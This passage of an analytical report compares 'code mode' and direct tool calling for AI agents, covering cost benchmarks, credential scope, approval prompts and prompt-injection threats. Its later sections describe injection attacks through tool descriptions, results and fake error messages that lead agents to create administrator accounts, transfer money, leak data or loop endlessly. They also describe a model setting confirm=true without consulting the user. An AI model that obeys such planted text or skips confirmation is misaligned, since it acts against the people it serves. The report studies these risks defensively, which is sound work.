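None of the differences in success rate was statistically significant. The 25% cost saving is much smaller than Rai's, but these agents started with only a few built-in tools, so there were few definitions to remove. When Codex repaired software, it saved money by combining several lookups in one script, making 17.1 tool calls per task instead of 22.9. Its scripts also returned less text. Only 1% of their outputs exceeded about 17,000 characters, while 1% of the normal tools' outputs exceeded about 40,000.

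Caching complicates such comparisons because the opening text may already be cached for one run but not another, and neither company documents a way to turn caching off. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by treating every run as if at least the usual amount of that text had been cached. When they ignored caching and priced every token at the full rate, the two significant savings were 24.4% and 17.8%, so the correction made little difference. But the runs had only a few definitions to cache, so this result doesn't show how much caching would reduce the savings for a service with thousands of endpoints.

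The Codex results also depend on the model following an instruction not to use its editing tool, because Codex has no setting that removes the tool. Recorded uses fell from 344 with the normal tools to 4 in the code-only condition, but the model could have edited files in ways this count missed.

### Larger catalogues and routers

To test what happens as the number of tools grows, Rai gave Qwen ten of the tasks along with up to 1,958 real tool definitions that the tasks didn't need.

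| Tools | Tokens, direct calling | Success, direct calling | Tokens, code mode | Success, code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16,076 | 90% | 4,112 | 100% |
| 200 | 148,047 | 80% | 7,766 | 100% |
| 2,000 | Too many for the context window | 0% | 11,942 | 90% |

With 200 tools, the tool definitions took about 47,000 tokens per turn, so three turns account for about 141,000 tokens, nearly the whole average for direct calling. Direct calling took 20.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds for code mode.

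Code mode's tokens per task nearly tripled between 42 and 2,000 tools, even though the definitions of its two functions stayed the same. The agent probably had to search more often or read longer results to find what it needed, and the 99.9% figure leaves out those tokens. Still, the number of tools grew almost 48-fold, so code mode scaled far better than direct calling. With ten tasks, a 90% success rate means one failure, and a difference that small can't show which method is more reliable.

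The overflow at 2,000 tools depends on the model's context window. Definitions for 2,000 tools would take roughly half a million tokens, judging by their length at 200 tools, and many commercial models can now hold that much. Those models could at least attempt the tasks by direct calling, but they would have to process all the definitions on every turn.

#### Does a router help?

The results don't confirm Rai's expectation that a router, which selects the tools before the agent starts, would improve code mode further. Rai ran another 119 tasks to get a clearer answer. Over all 238 tasks, the router raised Gemma's success rate from 87.8% to 94.5% and Nemotron's from 52.9% to 67.6%, while Qwen's fell from 99.6% to 98.3%.

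Rai judged the overall benefit with a score that combined success, tokens and time. One percentage point of success counted as much as 1,000 tokens or five seconds. None of the three differences in this score was statistically significant. The plan had called for about 300 tasks, so a router may still help weaker models. Qwen had little room to improve, and the router added a delay.

A router also gets worse as the catalogue grows. Rai's router chooses from a list of candidate tools, which included every tool the task needed in 65% of cases at 200 tools but only 44% at 2,000. In an early version, an agent that lacked a tool could request more as often as it liked, and each request added long definitions to its context. At 2,000 tools, this agent averaged 370,482 tokens and nearly four minutes per task, and succeeded in 40% of tasks. Once Rai limited the requests and let the agent search the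 full catalogue first, it averaged 34,490 tokens and 16 seconds, and succeeded in 90%. Code mode without a router still used fewer tokens and less time.

### Does the agent succeed as often?

In Rai's main test, all three models succeeded more often with code mode than with direct calling. The stubs in that test told the model how to call each function and included handwritten descriptions of what it returns. When Rai repeated the test without those descriptions, two of the models no longer succeeded more often with code mode.

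| Model | Direct calling | Code mode, return values not in stubs | Code mode, return values in stubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

The descriptions raised Nemotron's success rate by 39.5 points and Gemma's by 22.7. Without them, both models did much worse with code than with direct calling. With direct calling, a model sees each result before using it, so it doesn't need to guess the format. The descriptions raised Qwen's success rate by only 1.7 points, so it seems to have guessed well or recovered from its mistakes without them.

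Even with the descriptions, code mode's 2.5-point advantage over direct calling for Gemma could be due to chance. The gains of 13.4 points for Qwen and 19.3 for Nemotron are more convincing. However, Rai generated the 119 tasks from only 21 templates, so many are similar and together provide less evidence than 119 unrelated tasks would. When Rai allowed for this, code mode's lead on the combined score held for Qwen and Nemotron.

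The main weakness of this evidence is that one person designed the simulated company, the tasks and the stub descriptions, and improved the descriptions using tasks from the same templates. Rai didn't test real servers or commercial models, and switched off the models' extended reasoning. OpenAPI documents and some MCP tools already describe return values, but this test doesn't show whether those descriptions would help as much as handwritten ones.

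#### A test of 14 models

Patel and colleagues tested a wider range of models, five from Anthropic and nine from OpenAI, released between November 2024 and July 2026. The models did 309 tasks from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v4), which measures whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with direct calling, but the other three did enough worse to bring the overall average with code down to 77.0%, compared with 78.6% for direct calling.

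The difference comes from three OpenAI models. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% with direct calling to 55.0% with code, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. The other models average 82.3% with code and 78.0% with direct calling.

All three models often separated the lines of their Python programs with the two characters \n, despite instructions to use real line breaks. Programmers can use \n to represent a line break inside a piece of text, but Python rejects a program whose lines are separated this way. The test also ended after the first program, whether or not it had run. In ordinary use, an agent would see the error message and could try again, and the surrounding software might repair the fault automatically. The scores therefore probably exaggerate how badly these models would do in practice.

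Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, and they class the three as older models. That is wrong for GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano. Both of those earlier models did better with code than with direct calling. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model will write working programs and have to test the one they plan to use.

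Two versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol and Terra, gained the most, at 10.6 points each. They rose from 72.2% and 73.5% with direct calling to 82.8% and 84.1% with code. Their direct-calling scores were unusually low, well below the much older GPT-4o's, so part of the gain reflects that weak starting point.

#### Where the text and the tables disagree

Patel and colleagues also ran three smaller tests, and write that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with code as with direct calling in every one. This is true for the tasks with many independent calls, where all five scored 100% with both methods. But their tables show at least one model doing worse with code in each of the other two tests. One used chains of 2 to 20 calls. The other gave each model either only the definitions it needed or 128 definitions, most of them irrelevant. In each cell below, the score for direct calling comes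 before the score for code.

| Model | Chains of calls | Only the needed definitions | 128 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.5% / 73.1% | 93.5% / 83.9% | 87.1% / 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% / 88.5% | 90.3% / 83.9% | 93.5% / 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% / 92.3% | 93.5% / 83.9% | 87.1% / 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% / 94.2% | 87.1% / 83.9% | 83.9% / 80.6% |
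| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% / 96.2% | 87.1% / 87.1% | 90.3% / 87.1% |

Haiku's score on chains fell by 15 points with code, and four of the five models did worse with code in each of the last two columns. With only 52 chain tasks, and 31 tasks for each number of definitions, most of these differences could be due to chance, and so could the gains of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 on chains.

Across all 14 models, the extra definitions lowered the average score for direct calling by 2.3 points and raised the score for code by 5.5. Direct calling was still ahead with 128 definitions, at 81.3% against 78.1%, because code had started 11 points behind.

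Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed very many calls. With direct calling, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call when there were up to 70, but at 72 it left some out in a quarter of the tasks, and at 100 it never made them all. With code, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 even with direct calling, so the limit depends on the model.

#### Functions that return nothing new

Each function in this test only returns the arguments it received, which lets the researchers check those arguments automatically but makes the tasks unlike real work. In one task, the model must compute the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. A typical program calls the circumference function, discards the result, calculates the circumference itself and passes that number to the next function.

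An agent can't do this with DNS records, because it has to read each record's identifier from the API's response before it can delete the record. To do that in a program, it must know where the identifier is in the response. The test can show that most current models write correct arguments in code, but not how well they use results, which made the greatest difference to the weaker models in Rai's test.

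### Tasks that suit one call at a time

With code mode, the model has to decide what the program should do with results before seeing them. Felendler and colleagues found that this suits some tasks much better than others. Code did well on fixed sequences of calls and on tasks where one call leads to many independent ones, such as listing DNS records and then deleting 30 of them. The program can make those calls in parallel and combine the results. Code also did well with servers for mathematics, unit conversion and scientific computing, where the steps are predictable.

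Direct calling worked better when the agent had to judge what it found, for example to decide which search results were relevant or whether to try another query. The extra turns helped with some tasks that involved summarising Wikipedia articles or Reddit discussions, because the model could refine its answer as it read.

The two methods scored about the same on most tasks, but code scored lower on a few tasks with three servers because the model left out a condition when writing the program. With direct calling, the model might have noticed the problem after the next result and corrected it. The scores come from three AI judges based on GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, so small differences deserve little weight.

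The agent in this study tried to fit the whole task into one program and wrote another only if the first failed or gave a poor answer. Code mode doesn't require this. In Cloudflare's DDoS example, the agent writes four short programs and reads the output of most of them before continuing. An agent that works this way takes a few more turns, but it can change its plan and still keep long lists and documents out of its context. Felendler and colleagues didn't test this approach.

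Code mode is also weak at editing files, at least in Claude Code. Its normal editing tool replaces one passage with another in a single call. Without that tool, the model had to write a Python script for every change, and it wrote 40% more tokens when it repaired software. The increase was larger on tasks that required it to change more text. The total cost rose by 14.4%, mainly because of failed attempts. On the 49 tasks that the agent usually solved with every set of tools, the cost rose by only 4.1%. Neither increase was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues advise developers to keep the editing tools for agents that mostly modify code and often fail.

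## What is the agent allowed to do, and who can check it?

Code mode reduces how much the model has to read about an API, but what the agent may do still depends on the scope of its credential, which is the set of operations and resources the credential permits. An agent whose credential lets it delete DNS records can still delete them when the description of Cloudflare's API shrinks from a million tokens to a thousand.

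### Description size and scope

Under direct tool calling, an agent can perform an operation only if it has a tool for that operation and its credential permits it. Suppose a company wants an agent to list the DNS records that still point to an old server, without changing anything, but gives it an existing credential that can also edit DNS.

| What the model can call | What the credential permits | Can the agent list records? | Can it delete one? |
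|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that lists records | Reading and editing DNS | Yes | No |
| Tools that list and delete records | Reading and editing DNS | Yes | Yes |
| search() and execute() | Reading and editing DNS | Yes | Yes |
| search() and execute() | Reading DNS | Yes | No |

In the first row, the records are safe only because the agent has no tool for deleting them. With execute(), the agent can make any request the credential permits, unless the server's developers block some requests in the host code.

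Some developers rely on this difference between tools and credentials. Cloudflare gives the example of an MCP server that has permission to read a user's Gmail account but offers only a tool for reading travel booking notifications. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for an agent that investigates intrusions, also limits the credentials. Each tool runs under its own role in Amazon's cloud, with only the permissions it needs, so a mistaken call to one tool can't use the permissions of another.

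More often, servers offered few tools because each one took context to describe and work to maintain. Dunkel cites a study of 116 official MCP servers by Mastouri and colleagues, in which the median server exposed only 19% of the operations in the API behind it. With code mode, leaving out the other 81% no longer saves tokens. A broad credential takes up no more context than a narrow one and lets the agent do more, so users and developers have less reason to choose the narrow one.

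The old limit was never a dependable safeguard. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offered over 90 tools, some of them high-risk, and most MCP clients gave users no easy way to restrict an agent to the safe ones. Almost all clients also enabled new tools automatically. If a server's developers added a tool for deleting repositories, agents could use it without anyone approving it.

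### Why the sandbox doesn't settle the matter

Generated code in Cloudflare's sandbox can't reach the server's files or other websites, but it can call the API. The same request function can both read and delete data, according to the description of execute() reproduced on Claude Marketplaces, a directory site.

Suppose the model misreads the audit as a clean-up and writes a program that deletes the old records. The host adds the credential as usual, and the API deletes the records because the credential permits it. Every component has worked as its developers intended. The user's instruction to change nothing reaches the model but not the sandbox or the API.

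A developer could make the host reject everything except GET requests, but the HTTP method doesn't reliably indicate what a request does. Dunkel points out that many APIs use POST for searches, which change nothing, and that a GET request to an address such as /admin/reset-cache can have serious effects. Someone who knows the API has to classify its endpoints.

### What disappears with the named tools

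Dunkel, whose own system uses code mode, acknowledges in his paper that when two functions replace thousands of named tools, clients lose a convenient place to set permissions, check calls and record what happened.

If a client knows each tool by name, its permission rules can always allow listing DNS records but require asking the user before deleting them. If both happen inside execute(), a rule based on the tool's name has to treat them alike. Obot, whose gateway connects agents to MCP servers, warns customers in its upgrade notice for Cloudflare's server that tool names and parameters change because the docs, search and execute tools replace the product-specific ones. Any permission rule that refers to an old name would need rewriting.

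MCP also lets a server's developers annotate a tool as read-only or destructive. OpenAI's Codex uses these annotations to decide when to ask the user. But execute() can carry only one set of annotations for every program it runs. Codex will ask before an audit that only reads data if the developers mark execute() as destructive, and won't ask before a mass deletion if they mark it as read-only.

Clients can also check a named tool's arguments before anything runs. The schema for deleting a DNS record requires the record's identifier, so software between the model and the API can reject a call without one. The schema for execute() requires only text, so it accepts harmless and destructive programs alike. The API still checks each request, but only once the program is running, so the program could delete twelve records before the API rejects a malformed thirteenth request.

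The client's log becomes less informative for the same reason. Instead of a list of named operations, it now contains a program and whatever the program returned. Finding out which records the program deleted requires a log of the individual API requests. The provider can keep one, because each request still reaches the API separately. Dunkel says approval prompts and monitoring tools must be adapted to record these inner calls.

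A system can keep its description short and still avoid these losses. The Solo.io gateway that Malik and colleagues describe also gives the model only two functions, but the one that invokes a tool takes the tool's name and arguments. A client can therefore see which operation the model chose and check it against a schema, though the model has to request each operation separately.

### What an approval prompt shows

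These differences matter most to a person who has to decide whether the agent may continue.

| Design | What the person can see before approving | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool calling | An operation, such as deleting a DNS record, and the record's identifier | One deletion |
| Gateway with a function for invoking tools | The name of the chosen tool and its arguments | One deletion |
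| execute() | The text of a program, and possibly an account number | Every request the program makes |
| Cloudflare's experimental code mode runtime | The method that the program has reached, and its arguments | One call inside the program |

If a program has 40 lines and every request is plainly a GET to a DNS path, a reviewer can be fairly confident that it only reads data. A program that deletes 30 records can even be easier to judge than 30 separate deletion prompts that each show only an identifier, because the code shows the rule for choosing the records, such as a match with the old server's address.

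But programs can also hide the important decision. This could be part of a longer one:

```
const action = settings.apply ? "DELETE" : "GET";
for (const r of records.filter(isStale)) {
  await cloudflare.request({
    method: action,
    path: `/zones/${zoneId}/dns_records/${r.id}`
  });
}
```

To know whether these lines delete anything, the reviewer has to find where the program sets `settings.apply`. If the value comes from an earlier API response, the reviewer can't tell from the program's text. The reviewer also can't see how many records will match, because the program hasn't fetched them yet. And if the model left out a condition in `isStale`, every line may still look reasonable.

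Dunkel's format makes the agent's access easier to check. A DADL file lists every endpoint that its tools can reach, and the model's program can call only those tools. A reviewer can therefore tell which endpoints the program can reach, but not how often or in what order it will call them. Cloudflare's request function instead accepts a path that the program may build as it runs. Rai suggests that software could check scripts against typed stubs before they run, but leaves this to future work.

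#### How many people saw a prompt before?

Losing per-tool approval matters only if the client would otherwise require it, and most open-source clients don't. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source MCP clients, 25 of them applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 of the clients (16 applications and all 16 toolkits) have no approval step for ordinary tool calls, and only seven require approval for them.

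Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. Some of the rest refuse to run until the call includes a setting such as confirm=true, but the model can supply that itself. In 135 of 160 test runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included the setting in its first call, before the server had asked for it and without consulting the user.

The researchers paired the destructive tools in their sample with the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no approval step. The share fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour they took from the documentation. These are shares of possible combinations, not of calls or users, so they don't measure how often people approve deletions in practice. But in many of these combinations, switching to code mode would not remove an approval step, because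 the client never had one.

If every application asked for approval before using any tool that the tool's developers hadn't marked as read-only or non-destructive, the share without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But this requires a separate mark for each operation, which execute() can't provide.

#### Approval inside a running program

Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a runtime for developers who build their own agents, which restores some of this control. The runtime intercepts each call that the program makes to an outside service, and developers can mark methods that need approval. When the program reaches one, the runtime stops and the application can show the user the method and its arguments. If the user agrees, the runtime restarts the program from the beginning and supplies the recorded results of earlier calls, so those calls don't happen twice.

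The runtime also keeps a numbered log of the calls, with their arguments and usually their results, so a company can save tokens and still have a record that names each operation. If deletion needs approval and a program deletes 30 records one by one, it stops 30 times. Refusing the twentieth deletion ends the program without undoing the first nineteen. Cloudflare labels this software experimental, and the documentation covers the toolkit, not Cloudflare's hosted server for its own API.

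### Could an ordinary script always do this?

Companies have given credentials to scripts for decades. A ten-line maintenance script with permission to edit DNS could always delete every record in a domain without an approval prompt. If the credential and the API are the same, what has code mode made more dangerous?

It has added no authority, and this part of the objection is correct. Anyone who says that code mode gives an agent new permissions has confused the description with the scope. The differences lie in how the program comes to exist:

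| Question | Typical maintenance script | Typical program in code mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | A developer | A language model |
| When? | Before anyone puts it to use | During the task, after the agent has read the request and any data it fetched |
| Who reviews it? | Often a colleague, and the developer can test it first | Often nobody, or a user who sees an approval prompt |
| How often is the program new? | When a developer changes it | With each task, and often several times within one |

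The last two rows reinforce each other. A colleague can carefully read one new script a month, but an agent that handles 50 requests a day writes at least 50 programs. A script that has run correctly every night for a year also gives its owners some reason to trust tomorrow's run, while fifty successful programs are weaker evidence about the fifty-first because its code is different.

Dunkel's format treats the two kinds of program differently for this reason. A library's authors can write fixed programs that combine several tools, and the format flags any file that contains one so that reviewers treat it as code. The model writes its own programs only after a user asks for something, so nobody can review them with the library.

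The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the table. Developers also write scripts in a hurry, skip review and run them once on live systems. Those scripts carry much the same risk, and the objection is strongest against them. Direct tool calling has the problem too, since the model also chooses those calls during the task, and Yao and colleagues found that many clients run them without asking the user for approval.

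An agent's program can also be turned into an ordinary script. In Cloudflare's experimental runtime, a developer's application, but not the model itself, can save a program from an earlier run for the model to reuse. Cloudflare tells developers to check that the earlier run succeeded, because the software will save a failed program too. For recurring work, such as a monthly DNS audit, a company could have someone review the program once and then let the agent run that version. This removes most of the difference that the objection overlooks, but only for tasks that the company can foresee.

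### One gateway or many servers

One reply to the worry about lost controls is Dunkel's argument that a single shared gateway is easier to govern than separate MCP servers. Companies usually run one server for each service, and each server stores its own credential and applies its own rules. With a shared gateway, the company can replace or revoke a credential in one place, and a single log can show which user's agent used which tool with which credential.

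The gateway can also apply rules to kinds of operation instead of individual tools, since a company can review ten tools individually but not 1,500. DADL has four standard labels (read, write, admin and dangerous), and companies can add their own, for example for personal data. Dunkel suggests policies such as letting every employee use read tools, engineers also use write tools, and on-call staff use dangerous tools only during an incident. His gateway applies these rules to each call inside the program, so a deletion hidden in an otherwise harmless script is still checked.

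This is a convincing answer to the loss of per-tool permissions. It replaces thousands of settings, which few companies would have maintained, with a handful that someone might read. It also shows that the losses come from treating execute() as a single operation, which a gateway doesn't have to do.

However, the rules depend on the labels. A policy applies to a new tool as soon as someone adds its file to the library, so a destructive tool labeled "read" is immediately available to every employee. The 5.4% that remained in Yao and colleagues' calculation consists of destructive tools that their developers had apparently mislabeled as safe. Central storage also means that a fault in the gateway could expose every service at once. Dunkel describes his design and software but reports no test of how well they prevent harm, and he leaves open how strong the sandbox is.

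### What users grant

If the credential determines what the agent can do, the most important choice is which permissions the user grants when connecting the agent. Cloudflare's server uses OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise software to act for them without giving it their password. When an agent connects, its user selects permissions on a Cloudflare page. Carey explains that the server then limits the agent's credential to those permissions. For automated jobs, Cloudflare also accepts a credential that the customer creates by hand, choosing its scope.

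Other developers who used Cloudflare's OAuth system could request several permissions together, but users had to accept all of them or refuse the connection, unless the developer built a separate page for choosing. Cloudflare's *Improved OAuth experience for consent and management* (2026) announced in April that users could restrict an application to particular accounts and revoke its access later. In September, Cloudflare let developers mark individual permissions as optional, so users can decline those and still connect.

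*From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* (Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez) cites MCP servers as an example of the problem with all-or-nothing consent. A server may request broad permissions because an agent could in theory use them all, although most users wouldn't want to give an agent that much access. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) notes that the idea of optional scopes predates Cloudflare's feature. GitHub's documentation says users can grant less than an application requests, Google shows separate checkboxes for many permissions, and Microsoft lets applications ask for more access later.

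Cloudflare's defaults still favour broad access. According to Cloudflare's *Create an OAuth client*, every permission is required unless the developer makes it optional. The consent page preselects all requested permissions, including the optional ones. The user can remove optional permissions individually or choose "Read only", which keeps only the optional permissions that allow reading.

How often that happens is unknown. Vargas and colleagues report more than a million authorisations of third-party applications since June, but not how many permissions they included or how many users removed any. Most of those users couldn't have removed individual permissions because the option didn't exist yet. The claim that code mode leads people to grant broader access is therefore based on their incentives and Cloudflare's defaults, not on data about what they granted.

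Even a careful user can't always match permissions to tasks. Permission names such as "zone.read" and "workers-scripts.write" separate reading from writing, but they don't separate deleting 30 particular records from deleting all 400. The user also chooses permissions when connecting the agent, before knowing every task it will receive. InfoQ recommends requiring only read access, making write access optional, and having the agent check which permissions it has received and stop if it lacks one.

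For the DNS audit, the company can let the agent read records but not edit them. The API will then reject any deletion, however the program is written and whether or not anyone reviews it. If the company later wants the agent to remove the old records, someone has to authorise that separately. The company might reasonably grant both permissions at the start to avoid this extra step.

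## How can hostile text change the program that the agent writes?

A company that lets its agent edit records has to trust the programs the agent writes. The model bases each program on everything in its context, which often includes text from people outside the company. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in that text and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the host adds the company's credential to every request the program makes.

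Suppose the company asks its agent how many requests its firewall blocked yesterday. Each visitor's browser sends a short text that identifies the browser, and the firewall logs this text. An attacker can send any text instead. If the model reads the attacker's text and mistakes it for an instruction from the company, the next program it writes could switch off the firewall's rules. The sandbox wouldn't stop this if the credential permits changes to the rules.

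Programmers have long dealt with a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) explains that software can enforce the boundary between commands and data in a database language because the syntax separates them. A language model can only use the meaning and context of the words to tell the two apart, so the boundary is not exact.

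### Where outside text enters

| Text | Who could write it | Under direct calling | Under code mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | Developers of an MCP server, or contributors to a shared library | The model usually reads all of them at the start | The model reads all the stubs, or those its search returns |
| Tool results | Anyone whose text the service stores, such as a website's visitors | The model reads every result in full | The program receives them, and the model reads only what the program returns |
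| Error messages | Whoever runs the tool or the service behind it | The model reads the error in place of a result | The program can handle the error, but if the program fails, the model usually reads the message before rewriting it |

Cloudflare supplies the API description on its own server, so an outsider would first have to get text into Cloudflare's document. A portal or library that combines many services has descriptions from more authors. Community members contribute the files in Dunkel's public library, and the format lets them add hints on using an API, such as which call to make first. A malicious hint is hard to spot because legitimate hints are also instructions to the model.

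With results, the exposure depends on what the program returns. A program that examines the firewall log could end with either of these lines:

```
return blocked.length;
return blocked.slice(0, 10).map(e => e.userAgent);
```

The first returns only a number, so no visitor's text reaches the model. The second returns ten texts that visitors wrote. The model chooses between them, and it has a good reason to choose the second, because a sample helps it check its work.

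Developers have a similar choice with errors. In Anthropic's version of code mode, a tool's error goes to the running program, which can handle it. If a call times out, Claude receives the error in the program's output and typically tries again. Cloudflare's sample host code passes on only a numeric status, so an attacker can't use the error to send instructions.

### What hostile data can do to a running program

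Once a program is running, an instruction in the firewall log can't add a step to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a defence based on this, in which one model writes the program without seeing any untrusted data and a second model processes the data but can't change the program. Ordinary code mode offers this protection only until the program ends. The model that wrote the program then reads the output and may write another, as it does three times in Cloudflare's DDoS example.

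Even a program that nobody can change may act on false values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which alter what a program does, from attacks on data flow, which alter the values it uses. For example, if a program looks up an old server's address and deletes every DNS record that matches, an attacker who can falsify the address decides which records are deleted, even though the program would look correct to a reviewer.

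A carelessly written program can also run a tool result as code. Anthropic warns developers that tool results are strings that may contain commands, and that interpreting or running them creates a risk of code injection. The program then carries out an attacker's commands without the attacker having to persuade the model.

### Sixteen classes of attack

Felendler and colleagues produced the most detailed threat model for code mode so far. They assume that an attacker may control any text the agent receives, including file names, tool descriptions, results and error messages. The attacker doesn't control the sandbox at the start, and the software around the model works properly. The researchers sort sixteen classes of attack into five phases:

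| Phase | Classes | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 2 | Put instructions in file names, or give tools misleading names |
| Writing the program | 2 | Steer the model with hostile input or with a tool's error messages |
| Running the program | 3 | Get the program to run a result as code, alter a command built from a result, or hide a harmful payload until the program decodes it |
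| Returning the result | 3 | Falsify values, the structure of a response, or information about permissions |
| Effects on the surrounding system | 6 | Run arbitrary code, call system functions, send data out, read forbidden files, exhaust resources, or try to escape the sandbox |

The last six are consequences, because the paper assumes that harmful code is already running when they occur. The other ten are ways to influence the agent, and several of them also exist under direct calling.

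#### Four demonstrations

The researchers then built a database server that records who may open which doors. Its tools could run queries, manage sessions, add users and grant access. The researchers attacked an agent once in each of the first four phases, each time changing only the part of the server that the attacker would control.

| What the attacker controlled | What the agent did | Effect | Marked as working with direct calling? |
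|---|---|---|---|
| A file the agent read while looking for tools | Reversed the condition in its query | It returned people with access to the wrong doors and reported success | Yes |
| The description of a tool that opens a database connection | Followed a required step that cancelled the connection, then rewrote the program and did it again | It kept retrying and never completed the task | Yes |
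| The result of a tool that looks up a person's passkey | Put another person's passkey into its query | It returned the other person's records | No |
| An error message | Added two operations to the rewritten program | It created an administrator account and gave it full access | No |

Felendler and colleagues ran these attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and counted any departure from the expected behaviour as a success. They say success rates were consistent across the two models but don't report the rates. They don't describe any runs with direct calling, so a "no" in the last column could mean that the attack failed or that nobody tried it.

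None of the four seems to need generated code. The first two mislead the model about its task or tools, and the paper marks them as possible under both methods. The paper argues that the retry loop is worse in code mode because the agent rewrites its program automatically, whereas a person could step in between failed direct calls. But most of the open-source clients that Yao and colleagues examined don't stop for approval of ordinary calls, so often nobody would be there to step in. A limit on retries would end the loop under either method, and the paper's description of code mode includes one.

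In the passkey attack, the tool returns a false value with no instruction attached, and the agent uses it. Under direct calling, the model would see the passkey but couldn't tell whose it was, so it would probably copy the same value into its query. Reading the result would help only if something in it looked wrong, such as a different person's name next to the passkey. A program would miss that unless the model had included a check for it.

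The fourth attack can also work without code mode, although Felendler and colleagues call it exclusive to code mode because ordinary MCP agents treat errors as feedback that can't be executed. In their demonstration, the text of the error isn't executed either. The model reads it and decides to call two more tools, which a model can also do one call at a time. Two other papers describe fake errors misleading agents that call tools directly. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes an attack in which an agent asks for details of a medical article, receives a fabricated error, and copies a private phone number to a location the attacker chose. In one *VIGIL* (2026) case, a user asks for an account balance, the tool returns a fake report of a system crash, and the agent transfers money as the supposed remedy.

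An attack depends on code only if the program runs a result as code, decodes a hidden payload or tries to escape its sandbox. One table in the paper marks some of these attacks as tested, but none of the four demonstrations includes them. The demonstrations therefore show that hostile text can steer an agent in code mode, but not that code mode makes an agent easier to steer.

### Why error messages deserve particular attention

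Even if error attacks aren't unique to code mode, they may suit it well, because an agent whose program has failed needs to know why. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested how much this matters for coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. The attacker in their study controls one component of a project, such as a server that the developer's program contacts, and puts instructions in its responses. The researchers gave agents exactly the same hostile text in three places and measured how often the attack succeeded:

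| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging file in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log relevant to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A model that ignores an instruction in a file may well follow it when it is worded as an explanation of what just went wrong. In tests on a simple research agent, 94.8% of 3,000 attempts succeeded across ten attacks, five models and four programming languages. Commercial products resisted more often, but the attacks still succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Both resisted several attacks that named a suspicious command outright, but became vulnerable when the researchers reworded the request as general troubleshooting advice.

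Fu and colleagues also built a more convincing version of the retry loop. The hostile component included instructions on how often agents should repeat their tests, which made the agents use over 2,000 times as many tokens in total as the task normally needs.

These agents could use a shell and the developer's files, so the rates don't apply directly to a sandbox that can only call an API. But code mode has the same cycle of running a program, reading the error and trying again. The host's developers can decide how much of an API's error text the model sees, and this experiment suggests that the decision matters a lot.

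### Does code mode make attacks succeed more often?

The only direct comparison here is Rai's small pilot, which used the simulated company from the main study. Tool results contained hostile instructions, and Rai checked the company's data afterwards to see whether the attack had worked. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B in every run.

| Method | Runs | Attack success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
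| Direct calling | 108 | 0.148 | 16 |
| Code mode | 108 | 0.093 | 10 |
| Router and code mode | 108 | 0.000 | 0 |

Direct calling and code mode differed by six successful attacks. Even if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five. They weren't independent, since the 108 runs with each method covered only six tasks, and only one style of hostile text worked. We therefore can't tell from the pilot which method is safer. The results are some evidence against code mode making injection dramatically easier, but the pilot could have missed a moderate increase.

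The agent's limited set of tools explains the zero more simply than better judgement by the model does. The router left the agent with about 2.4 tools on average, and the tool the attacker needed usually wasn't among them. Without that tool, an agent that obeyed the hostile text still couldn't carry out the attack. The benefit is real, but it comes from withholding tools, whereas code mode with search and execute gives the agent access to the whole API.

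#### Misleading the router

A router also reads tool descriptions, so an attacker can target it through them. Rai added one malicious tool to the catalogue. Its description contained an order to select it for every task. A router built by prompting a general language model selected the tool in all 39 tasks. Two milder descriptions never worked on that router.

Rai's fine-tuned router, which scores each tool separately, selected the malicious tool in 62% of tasks, compared with 69% for the same model without fine-tuning. With 39 tasks, that difference could easily be chance. Selecting a tool only makes it available, and the agent would still have to call it. But the protection in the pilot depended on the dangerous tool being unavailable, and a single sentence in a description can make it available. Rai concludes that nobody should use a router's output to decide what an agent is authorised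 to do.

### How well do current models resist?

Attacks that researchers design can be much more effective than the ones people actually use. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attacks that used hidden text on GitHub to address AI agents, and replayed them against five current models with simulated tools. All 43 failed against four of the models. The fifth, a small and fast one, complied in about one case in five. Most of these successes involved agents that sort new bug reports. Developers often choose small models for that job because the agent runs on every report.

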